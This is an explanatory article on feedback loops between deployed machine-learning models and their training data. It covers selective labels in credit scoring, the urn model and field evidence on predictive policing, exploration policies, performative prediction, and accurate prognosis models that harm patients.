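# Feedback loops between training data, model bias and deployed performance

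## What is a feedback loop between a model and its data?

A feedback loop between a machine-learning model and its data is a cycle in which a deployed model changes the data that developers later use to train or judge it, or to train its successor. A machine-learning model is a program fitted to past examples to make predictions about new ones, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, which video a viewer will click on, or which word comes next in a sentence. Once the model is in use, its predictions lead to decisions, the decisions affect what happens and what people record, and some of those records end up in the next training set. Lenders and video platforms run systems like this, as do police forces that send patrols where a model predicts crime and then record the crime the patrols find. Similarly, text written by a language model can end up on the web pages that developers use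 to train the next one.

### A loan-scoring model, round by round

The feedback loop is easiest to see in consumer credit, where Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) call it the "acceptance loop" in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. A lender starts with a file of past customers that records each customer's features (the facts known when they applied) and label (whether they repaid). The lender trains a model on this file to estimate each new applicant's probability of default, and lends to applicants whose probability is below some threshold. Months later, once these borrowers have repaid or defaulted, the lender adds their features and labels to the file. Rejected applicants add no label, since nobody can know whether they would have repaid. Researchers call outcomes that are recorded only for the chosen cases selective labels. The lender then trains a new version of the model on the enlarged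 file and uses it to score the next applicants. One pass through training, deployment and data collection is a generation.

A lender's loan records soon stop resembling the people who apply. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, gave researchers data on 39,579 accepted applications and another 1,967 it had approved at random, including some from people it would normally have turned away. Among the accepted customers, 39% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 66% in the random sample.

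Kozodoi and colleagues ran the loop for 500 rounds on artificial applicants, and the model improved as its training data grew. However, it never caught up with a comparison model trained on the outcomes of all applicants, including rejected ones. Its bad-loan rate was about six percentage points higher on average. The simulated lender would have had trouble noticing the problem, because the model appeared to let through only about 1.4% bad loans when tested on its own accepted customers. On a representative sample of applicants, the rate was about 21%.

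### Data quality, and three things called bias

Good training data have accurate labels, cover the groups the model will meet, and measure the quantity that its users care about. Each of these can fail separately and needs a different repair. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles too often, and it improves when she adds more pictures of women to the training data. Her co-worker has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings and gives women lower scores. He also collects more data on women, but the disparity remains. The smile detector's data had included too few women, so adding more helped. The hiring data recorded the raters' opinions instead of the candidates' ability, so more ratings from the same raters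 repeated the error.

Real datasets fail in both ways. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an example of a mismatched quantity, a health-care algorithm that was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs. Its designers used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need, and the algorithm passed over Black patients who should have had extra support. Labels can also be less accurate for one group than for another. Doctors miss some painful conditions more often in women, so "diagnosed" is a worse label for "ill" in women than in men.

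The word "bias" covers at least three things in this literature:

- Dataset bias is a systematic difference between what a dataset records and the population or quantity it is meant to represent.
- Group disparity is a difference between groups in a model's error rates or decisions.
- Bias amplification is the amount by which a skew in a model's outputs exceeds the same skew in its training data.

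An example shows how they differ. Suppose that 60 of every 100 applicants in each of groups A and B would repay. The lender's file shows 60 for A but only 50 for B, because a debt collector reported B's late payments more strictly. The first three rows below use that file with different models. In the last row, the collector was fair and B really does repay less often.

| Case | Would repay (A / B) | File shows (A / B) | Model approves (A / B) | Dataset bias | Group disparity | Amplification |
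|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies the file | 60 / 60 | 60 / 50 | 60 / 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Model exaggerates | 60 / 60 | 60 / 50 | 65 / 45 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Model dampens | 60 / 60 | 60 / 50 | 57 / 53 | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Groups really differ | 60 / 50 | 60 / 50 | 60 / 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Dataset bias stays at 10 points in the first three rows while the other two measures change. Between the first row and the last, dataset bias falls to zero but group disparity stays the same. The last row shows what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias, where the data describe the world correctly and the problem lies in the world itself. Whether a lender should act on such a difference is a question of values that can't be settled by auditing the file.

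Disparity here means a gap in approval rates. Baumann lists two other common fairness measures, equal error rates and equal reliability of the decisions, and a model can satisfy one and fail another. Error rates are also hard to measure in lending because doing so requires knowing who would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a disparity measured only among accepted people can be zero when the true disparity is not.

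Measuring amplification does not require a view on what a fair outcome would be. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, explains that a model that treats men and women differently counts as amplifying only if its rates differ from those in the training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the data's rate from the model's rate for each pair of group and label. It counts the difference as positive if it is in the direction of the data's existing skew, then averages over the pairs. This measure would give 5 points for the second row of the table, because it averages the two groups' shifts where the table adds them. A score of zero means that the model is exactly as skewed as its data, which may be very skewed.

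Hall and colleagues studied why models exaggerate biases in their data. They inverted some of the pictures in standard image sets, more often for one label than the other, so that inversion became a clue to the label. Models amplified this bias mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the thing they were supposed to classify. A model with little capacity relied on the easier clue.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

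The vocabulary of loops comes from engineering. *An Introduction to Feedback* (Martin, 1997), an MIT teaching text, begins with a room that turns cold. People put on sweaters, which doesn't change the room's temperature, so the chain of causes stops there. Engineers call this an open loop. The cold also trips the thermostat, which starts the furnace, which warms the room. This chain leads back to the room's temperature, where it began, so it is a closed loop, or feedback.

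Retraining a model creates a feedback loop only if the system's decisions affect the new data or which of them reach the training set. A model that forecasts rainfall may be retrained every month on the latest measurements, but there is no loop because its forecasts do not affect how much rain falls. A lender's model can likewise shift after a recession raises defaults everywhere, but that shift is not feedback because the model did not cause the recession.

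The thermostat is a balancing loop, which shrinks an initial difference. When the temperature falls, the loop brings it back up. A reinforcing loop enlarges the difference. Martin's example is a flask of bacteria that double every half hour. More cells mean more divisions, so 100 cells become 25,600 in four hours.

Engineers call reinforcing loops "positive" and balancing loops "negative". The signs refer to the direction of the change, not to whether it is welcome. A prejudice that deepens with each generation of a model is an example of positive feedback, and so is a product that gains users because its users' data keep improving it. Writers on fairness do not always follow this usage. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, mention a survey that calls the process in which prison cuts people off from finance and so raises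 reoffending a "negative feedback loop". Here "negative" means harmful, but an engineer would call the loop positive because it is reinforcing.

Correctly identifying a loop as reinforcing or balancing is not enough to predict where a system will end up. Reinforcing loops can level off (an approval rate cannot fall below zero), and balancing loops can overshoot and oscillate. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether a system reaches a stable state and whether people want that state.

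*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) makes the simpler, popular argument that biased models produce biased outcomes, which become more biased training data. Its toy model multiplies bias by a constant factor β each generation. With β at 1.1, a skew of 10 points would reach about 26 points after ten generations. A constant factor is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Hall and colleagues, which the paper cites as evidence that models amplify bias. In those experiments, amplification was zero when the data had no skew, grew with the skew for most of the range, and disappeared or turned negative once the skew was total. The toy model also assumes that a biased decision always makes the next dataset more biased, but that depends on how the decision gets back into the data.

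### Five routes from a decision back to the data

Pagan and colleagues sorted feedback loops into five types, based on which part of the system a decision affects, and checked the scheme against 24 papers on automated decision-making.

- Sampling: the decision changes who comes before the model next. Speakers whose accents a voice assistant keeps getting wrong may stop using it.
- Individual: the decision changes the person. A news recommender can shift the political opinions of the people who read what it recommends.
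- Feature: the decision changes the observed facts about a person. A borrower's credit score rises after a repaid loan and drops after a default.
- Outcome: the decision changes the result that the model was predicting. A lender that sees a high risk may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.
- Model: the decision determines which cases enter the training set. A hiring algorithm gets data on the skills of the people the firm hired and of nobody else.

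All five routes can occur at once in lending. They are easy to confuse because a person's circumstances and their record often change together. When a credit score drops, the borrower may have become less able to pay, or only the score may have changed. Some applicants open several credit lines to make their credit records look better, though this doesn't make them any better able to repay.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models the feature route with a rule adapted from earlier work on lending. A score x becomes x + b⁺ after a repaid loan and x + b⁻ after a default, where b⁺ is positive and b⁻ negative, and stays at x after a rejection. If repayment adds 10 points and default takes away 30, approving a group of applicants raises their average score only if more than three in four repay. Below that rate, the loans lower the average, and the lender's next model receives lower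 scores on average for the group than the last one did.

Each route also tends to affect the data differently. The sampling and model routes affect coverage. The feature and outcome routes affect measurement, since the recorded facts or results may no longer match what they are supposed to represent. The individual route changes the people themselves, so even a perfectly accurate dataset can reflect the effects of earlier unfair decisions.

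Pagan and colleagues simulated these loops on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where a recommender decides whether to show each user a certain item. In the sampling version, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size. The second group, which was less interested in the item on average, shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. The groups had started almost equal in size, so the loop created the imbalance. In the individual version, recommendations strengthened the interest of users who got them and weakened everyone else's, and the gap in interest between the two groups widened. In the outcome version, the model started unbiased, but by the end its predictions of users' interest were off by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, too high for one group and too low for the other.

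In the remaining two versions, feedback reduced the error instead. In the feature version, the platform at first underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2, but the error had nearly disappeared after 50,000 steps, as new clicks replaced the old, faulty observations. In the model version, retraining reduced the prediction error quickly for the first group and much more slowly for the second, whose members seldom got the recommendation and so seldom produced data. Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias.

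That finding shows only what is possible, because the researchers chose the rules of each simulation and those rules determined much of the outcome. The second group dwindled partly because newcomers followed the majority. The feature loop corrected itself because the simulated platform measured new clicks without error. A lender working from a debt collector's reports could not count on such accurate data.

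## What happens when a system's decisions determine which cases it records?

Lending and hiring produce selective labels because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have turned out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains selective labels with an example from the courts. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can learn whether that person would have come to court if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

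A lender's records reveal only one of the two kinds of mistake its model can make. If the model approves a bad borrower, the lender records the default and the next version can learn from it. A good borrower whom the model rejects leaves no repayment record, so that mistake can persist however many times the model is retrained.

Decision-makers may also act on information that isn't recorded. Suppose a judge tends to release defendants whose families come to court, but the files don't mention families. If family support makes people more reliable, released defendants will do better than detained ones whose files look the same. A model trained on the released group will then underestimate the risk of detained defendants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial identification in this situation, which means the data narrow the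 answer to a range. To get a single answer, its method must assume that the recorded facts account for the judge's choices and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release.

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Missing data is harder to identify here than in lending, where the lender knows which labels are missing. A district without patrols has fewer incidents on file, and a model that works from counts can't distinguish it from a district with little crime.

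### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The other district adds nothing that day. The model makes the favourable assumption that officers discover crime at each district's true rate and record it without prejudice, so only the choice of district depends on past records.

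Suppose that a visit to A turns up a crime with probability 0.6 and a visit to B with probability 0.4, and that the file starts with ten incidents from each. The goal that Ensign and colleagues set is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime, so A should get 60%. Write a and b for the two counts. On an average day the file gains:

- 0.6 × a/(a + b) incidents from A
- 0.4 × b/(a + b) incidents from B

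Dividing each gain by the district's own count gives growth rates of 0.6/(a + b) for A and 0.4/(a + b) for B. A's count therefore always grows 1.5 times as fast as B's in percentage terms, so a/10 = (b/10)^1.5. When B's count reaches 40, A's is 80, and when B's reaches 1,000, A's is 10,000.

| Visits so far | Incidents on file, A | Incidents on file, B | Share of patrols going to A |
|---|---|---|---|
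| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| about 71 | 34 | 23 | 60% |
| about 192 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| about 19,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

At first the loop corrects the file, which had wrongly shown equal crime. After about 71 visits the counts match the true ratio of 3 to 2, but then they overshoot it. A now gets 60% of the visits and also yields more recorded crime per visit. Its higher crime rate is in effect counted twice, so new incidents are recorded in a ratio of 0.6 × 0.6 to 0.4 × 0.4, or 9 to 4.

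Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference. Their example uses rates of 11% and 10%. But the proof describes the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. Under the same average dynamics, again starting from ten incidents each, the higher-rate district's count would reach twice the other's only after about 288,000 visits. A large number of old incidents in the records slows the divergence further, because each new incident then changes the proportions less.

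If the two districts have equal crime rates, the file on average keeps the ratio it started with. A file that begins with 20 incidents to 10 stays at 2 to 1 on average, so the initial bias persists without growing. Individual runs drift at first and then settle at a random split. District A's final share of patrols follows a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting counts. With ten incidents each, that share averages 50% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With one incident each, every split is equally likely. Two districts with the same crime rate can therefore receive unequal patrols indefinitely, and the police would never learn from their file that the rates are equal.

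### Public reports and a correction

Police also hear about crime from victims and witnesses, who can call whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues added such reports to the urn, again assuming that they track the true crime rates. If reported and discovered incidents carry equal weight in the example above, a visit to A adds an average of 0.6 to A's count and 0.2 to B's, and a visit to B adds 0.3 to A's and 0.4 to B's. If x is A's share of the file, the process settles where x² + 4x − 3 = 0, which puts x at about 65%. Accurate reports therefore keep A's share from running away to 100%, but it stays about five points above the correct share. If reports make up only a tenth of the weight, A's share settles at about 84%.

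The proposed correction removes the double counting. Whenever the officer discovers a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the incident to the file only if that ball is the other colour. An incident discovered in a district that gets 90% of the patrols therefore has a 10% chance of entering the file. When the counts in the example are 80 and 40, the officer would discover about 40 crimes in A and 13 in B over the next 100 visits, a ratio of 3 to 1. The filter keeps a third of A's and two thirds of B's, leaving about 13 and 9, which restores the true ratio of 3 to 2. It also discards more than half of the discovered incidents. The police could instead keep them all and weight each one inversely to the patrol rate, as survey statisticians do when some people were more likely than others to be sampled. Reported incidents don't need this filter because they don't depend on where the officer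 went.

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter with data from Oakland, California. One district had 609 recorded drug incidents and another had 7, although public health data suggested a much smaller gap, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.36 incidents of drug use per day. Based on those estimates, the first district should have received 61% of patrols. In 1,000-day simulations that used only discovered incidents, the urn model assigned nearly all patrols to that district. With the filter, the district's share settled near 61%. The researchers also ran PredPol, a commercial predictive policing program, for a simulated year on the same data. Its predictions varied widely from run to run, but with the filter they fluctuated around the correct ratio.

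The correction relies on assumptions that may fail in practice. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work where discovered or reported incidents don't track true crime, and there is considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. It also requires every district to have some chance of a visit, because no weighting can recover incidents from a place where officers never go. The urn model ensures this by choosing districts at random. But PredPol, as one large US police force used it, selected the 24 highest-risk boxes in each police district on every shift.

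### Evidence from Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

PredPol treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes. Each recorded incident raises the predicted risk of more crime in the same small area, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The predicted rate at time t is μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)), where μ is the area's background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past incidents, θ scales the increase after each incident and ω sets how quickly the increase fades. Race isn't an input. An area's predicted rate rises with any recorded incident, whether a resident reported it or an officer came across it.

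Kristian Lum and William Isaac published the best-known demonstration of the problem in 2016. They gave PredPol's algorithm Oakland's drug crime records and generated predictions for every day of 2011. According to the American Mathematical Society (AMS), the algorithm flagged the same areas that had disproportionate numbers of drug arrests in 2010. Black people would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white people, although, as Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports, estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups. When Lum and Isaac also simulated patrols discovering more crime where the algorithm sent them, its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

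The Oakland study used none of PredPol's actual predictions, as The Markup (2021) points out, so it does not describe what happened in a city that used PredPol. Drug offences are also unusually likely to produce a feedback loop, because the people involved rarely call the police. Critics had asked whether the findings applied to PredPol, which uses crime reports and not arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the original article had described them in simplified terms. But a "crime report" can also record something an officer found, so the label alone doesn't show whether patrols created the data.

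*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a randomised trial that ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler are co-founders of PredPol. Each day, a random draw decided whether the algorithm or a human analyst produced the officers' map of 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. The officers did not know which map they had. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. The trial had 510 usable days across the three divisions.

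The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's (p = 0.70). The result was similar for arrests inside the boxes alone (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. The algorithm's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analyst's, but also roughly twice as much crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions, and in the third they were lower in the algorithm's boxes (8.5%) than in the analyst's (14.9%).

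This is good evidence that replacing these analysts' maps with these predictions did not cause a large shift in who was arrested, but much weaker evidence about feedback. The two kinds of map alternated daily within the same division, so any incident that the algorithm's patrols added to the records could also influence the analyst's next map. A feedback loop could therefore have affected both arms of the trial without producing a difference between them. Analysts' own hot spots may also be biased, and the trial had no comparison with patrols that ignored past crime. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether arrests were biased to begin with, and that they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest. They add that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or discretionary offences as inputs.

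Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to observing the link between patrols and records. The study covers an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people where police used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes PredPol used to generate its boxes. The software kept generating boxes from the original crimes as well, but officers no longer received them. Jabri compared the original type of box from before the change, when officers had been told to patrol them, with the same type from after it, when they hadn't. The comparison adjusted for each box's recent crime and for whether it was also among the new boxes.

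Sending patrols to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or around 30%, and crime did not appear to move to neighbouring boxes. But calls about gunfire rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, roughly doubling, and there was weaker evidence of a rise in traffic incidents. Across the boxes and their immediate surroundings, arrests of white people for serious violence fell while those of Black people did not, and the difference was statistically significant. Arrests in traffic incidents inside the boxes shifted disproportionately towards Black people. These racial results differ from those in Los Angeles, but the Los Angeles trial compared an algorithm with an analyst, while Jabri compared a patrol request with no request.

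The third body of evidence is a simulation of Baltimore by Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They compared PredPol with two versions of hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. One version used the past month of records and the other used a year or more. The simulation used real crimes from 2019 and ran for 300 days, with 40 or 400 officers who each had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in their neighbourhood. Every night the detected crimes went into the records used to set the next day's patrols. The eight settings covered either all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and in half of the settings the public also reported 40% of crimes.

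PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence relative to crime in six. But its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month hot-spot method and three for the longer one, and this unevenness grew fastest under PredPol in most settings. By the last day, the longer hot-spot method was detecting the most crime in six settings, so PredPol's better averages partly reflect its strong start. The urn model suggests why the two methods differ. Each new incident has less influence in a long record where all incidents count equally, whereas PredPol gives extra weight to recent crime.

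PredPol was not the worst on every measure, as the racial gap in average police numbers changed fastest under the one-month method in five of the eight settings. The direction of the bias also depended on which crimes the data included. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods with aggravated assaults alone, but with all recorded crimes they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Where a racial gap narrowed, it was because patrols that initially favoured one group's neighbourhoods were moving towards the other's, so the gap might have widened again later.

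These comparisons depend on what counts as the true level of crime. As Semsar and colleagues note in the preprint, the simulation treats the city's records as if they contained every crime. If past policing had already inflated the records for some neighbourhoods, a method could score as fair by following those records. The simulation also assumes that patrols don't deter crime, whereas Jabri found a substantial deterrent effect.

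### Has a runaway loop occurred in a deployed system?

None of these studies shows a complete feedback loop in real policing. The urn model proves that a runaway loop follows from certain assumptions, and the Oakland and Baltimore studies simulate the patrols that supply the new data. The Los Angeles trial used real patrols but did not track whether they became more concentrated as records accumulated. Jabri's study shows that real PredPol patrols changed the number of recorded incidents, which is a necessary part of a loop, but it does not examine how those incidents affected later predictions and patrols.

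In Jabri's results, gunfire calls rose where officers went. These calls were among PredPol's inputs in that jurisdiction, so on their own they would tend to bring the patrols back. Burglary, robbery and car theft fell where officers went, which would lower a box's score and send patrols elsewhere. This second effect is a balancing loop that works by changing crime itself rather than through selective recording. The fall in serious crime was more than five times the rise in gunfire calls, so the net effect on PredPol's inputs was probably balancing. In a 2023 version of the paper, Jabri likewise concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the prediction.

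So it matters a great deal whether a system's data come mainly from officers or from the public. Drug possession and traffic offences usually enter the records because an officer was there, which is close to the urn model. A stolen car enters the records because its owner reports it, even if police are patrolling elsewhere. At a US National Academies workshop, Andrew Ferguson argued that unbiased tools would exclude crimes discovered by police, along with quality-of-life and public-disorder offences (*Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches*, 2025).

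Excluding those crimes would weaken the loop but leave other errors in the data. Semsar and colleagues describe a study by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated crime in Bogotá and then removed incidents to match how often victims in each district report them. Two prediction methods placed too few hot spots in districts where people seldom call the police, whatever the actual crime rate. The study did not simulate patrols, so the bias came from the dataset without any feedback. Patrols may also affect reporting. The extra gunfire calls in Jabri's data could have come from officers or from residents who were more willing to call with police nearby.

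### Learning about rejected borrowers

In lending, applicants below the cut-off are the equivalent of an unpatrolled district. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) describe a hypothetical new bank that needs at least 70% of its loans repaid. It first lends only to people above some credit score, then trains a model on the results and lets the model decide. The researchers sampled 10,000 scores from distributions in US credit data for each of a range of starting cut-offs. When the bank started at 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model was nearly useless for making lending decisions. The bank had seen only good credit scores and had to guess about the rest, and more data of the same kind did not help.

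More lenient starting points gave nearly optimal results in this example. But starting low isn't a general solution, because the bank learns nothing about the people a fixed cut-off rejects. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a bank never reaches the best rule if its first rule is stricter than the best one and no update loosens the rule for people it already rejects. Some common learning algorithms behave this way because they change only when they make errors on their training data. If everyone the bank approved repaid as predicted, there are no errors, and the algorithm leaves the cut-off where it was.

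The solution is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval, which Kilbertus and colleagues call an exploring policy. The same condition was necessary for a single answer in the 2026 work on selective labels. The chance can be small, and it need not be strictly random, since approving every n-th applicant who would otherwise be rejected could also work. The bank then weights each outcome by the inverse of the applicant's chance of approval. An approved applicant who had a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, to also represent the nine similar people the bank turned away. Ensign and colleagues' correction uses the same arithmetic. One version of the policy approves everyone the model expects to be profitable and approves others at random, with lower odds for those who look riskier.

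Exploration costs money when the model is right. Suppose a bank earns 0.3 units on a repaid loan and loses 0.7 on a default, so it breaks even at 70% repayment. If the model predicts that only 40% of some group would repay, and it is correct, 100 trial loans to that group lose the bank about 30 units. If 80% would in fact repay, the trial earns about 10 units, and so does every later batch of 100 loans that the bank would have refused under the old cut-off. Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and how many such applicants will come later.

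Kilbertus and colleagues measured this trade-off on records from Broward County, Florida, from COMPAS, a tool that scores offenders' risk of reoffending. They simulated 200 rounds of parole decisions in which the system learned about rearrest only for people it released. Fixed cut-offs did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook them and by round 100 had produced more total benefit. The exploring policies also produced smaller gaps between white and non-white people's release rates, without being instructed to. The experiment treats the COMPAS records as ground truth, though they probably had selective labels of their own. It also assumes that no unrecorded information affects both decisions and outcomes.

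An average gain over many rounds may still be hard to justify to the people involved. Kilbertus and colleagues consider fully random decisions unacceptable in criminal justice, where they would mean releasing defendants on a coin toss, and call for a wider ethical debate about using chance there at all. The stakes are lower in lending, but the losses can be considerable. Most of the borrowers in Monedo's random sample fell at least three months behind on their payments. Defaulting also harms borrowers, because it damages their credit record and makes the next loan harder to get.

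## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome?

A lender has no repayment records for the people it rejects, and its model can also affect the records of those it accepts. If a high risk score leads to a higher interest rate, and the higher rate leads to a default, the lender records a real default that its own prediction helped to cause. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it changes the distribution of the data it is meant to predict. A traffic forecast is performative when drivers change their routes because of it.

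### Retraining a model on its own effects

Textbook machine learning assumes that all the data come from one fixed distribution D, meaning a set of possible cases and outcomes and how often each occurs. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), a distribution that depends on the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model that developers might deploy then has its own distribution, and they see only the one for the model they chose.

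Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate for a group of borrowers and sets their interest rate accordingly. The actual default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate. With no prediction in use, 10% of borrowers default, so the first model predicts 10%. The bank sets interest based on that prediction, which raises defaults to 15%. The bank retrains, predicts 15%, and defaults rise to 17.5%. With further retraining, the default rate levels off at 20%, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%.

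If each predicted point added 1.2 points to the default rate instead of half a point, the sequence would be 10%, 22%, 36.4%, 53.7%, and keep rising until nearly everyone defaulted. The loop can also be balancing. If the bank offered help to risky borrowers, each predicted point might lower the default rate by half a point. With retraining, the rate would then go from 10% to 5%, 7.5% and 6.25%, swinging less each time until it settled at about 6.7%.

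The theory describes such sequences with four terms:

- Repeated retraining means fitting each new model to the distribution that the previous one produced.
- A stable point is a model that fits its own distribution best, so that retraining returns the same model. The bank's is 20%.
- An optimal point is the model with the lowest error on its own distribution, out of all the models the bank could have deployed.
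- Sensitivity, written ε, is the most that the distribution can shift per unit of change in the model. It is 0.5 in the bank's first case and 1.2 in the second. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

Their main theorem is that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β. Both γ and β describe the loss, the measure of a model's errors that training minimises. The loss must be bowl-shaped when plotted against the parameters. Strong convexity, γ, is the bowl's minimum upward curvature, so a high γ means steep sides and a definite lowest point. Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope can change when the parameters or the data change.

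The proof traces how a change in the deployed model affects the next retraining. If the model changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most ε × β, which moves its minimum by at most ε × β/γ. When ε × β/γ is below 1, each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the changes shrink toward zero. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1. The bank's first case is under that limit and its second is over it.

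A system that doesn't meet the condition may still settle. But for each of the three requirements (strong convexity, smoothness and low sensitivity), Perdomo and colleagues construct a case without it in which retraining never settles. They also describe a case where the response is abrupt: the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A navigation app would behave like this if every driver avoided the road that the app predicted would be jammed.

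These assumptions exclude many real systems. The loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, which is one reason *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead. The original theory also assumes that the same model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed, which leaves out lasting effects, such as a credit record that gets worse with each default. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice developers stop once the updates become small.

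### Accurate about a world it helped to make

At the stable point, the bank predicts that 20% of borrowers will default, and 20% do. The model would pass any test of accuracy on new data, yet half of those defaults would not have happened without the model. Earlier in the process, the bank predicted 10% and 15% defaulted. A test would show that gap, but a recession could produce the same one. Retraining, the usual remedy, closes the gap without lowering the default rate.

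Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, note that Perdomo and colleagues' framework doesn't include the case where no model is deployed, so the effect of deployment can't be defined within it. To measure that effect, the bank would need outcomes from similar borrowers whose terms did not depend on the model, ideally borrowers it had picked at random.

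A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one available either. If the bank ignored its data and predicted no defaults, 10% of borrowers would default and its average squared error would be 0.10, compared with 0.16 at the stable point. Retraining never finds this solution because each round treats the current default rate as fixed.

In that example, the more accurate model is also better for borrowers, but this is not always the case. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the two points differ, and the same arithmetic applies to two equally common types of borrower. Suppose that 70% of one type and 30% of the other would default if scores had no influence, and that a score above 50% raises the true risk, and one below 50% lowers it, by a fifth of the score's distance from 50%. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which exactly match the actual default rates under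 it. The model with the lowest error instead predicts about 83% and 17%, while the actual rates under it are about 77% and 23%. Its exaggerated scores push the two types' default rates further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict but also causes more of the riskier borrowers to default.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the distance between stable and optimal points is at most proportional to ε. So when ε is small, meaning outcomes barely respond to predictions, a bank that retrains its model until it settles will end up close to the lowest error it could have achieved. This result covers only the model's error, so the borrowers may or may not be better off.

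### When an accurate forecast harms patients

The bank's problem also arises in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital starts offering it only to patients with the longest predicted survival, using a model based on the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so the hospital stops treating them, even though they benefit most from radiotherapy because their tumours respond better to it.

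The usual checks can miss this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them live for six months with radiotherapy, compared with 20% without it. Among patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% live that long either way. The hospital used to treat everyone, so its model predicts 40% survival for the first group and 60% for the second. Once the hospital stops treating the first group, their survival drops to 20%.

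Hospitals often judge such models by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who survived above one who died. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

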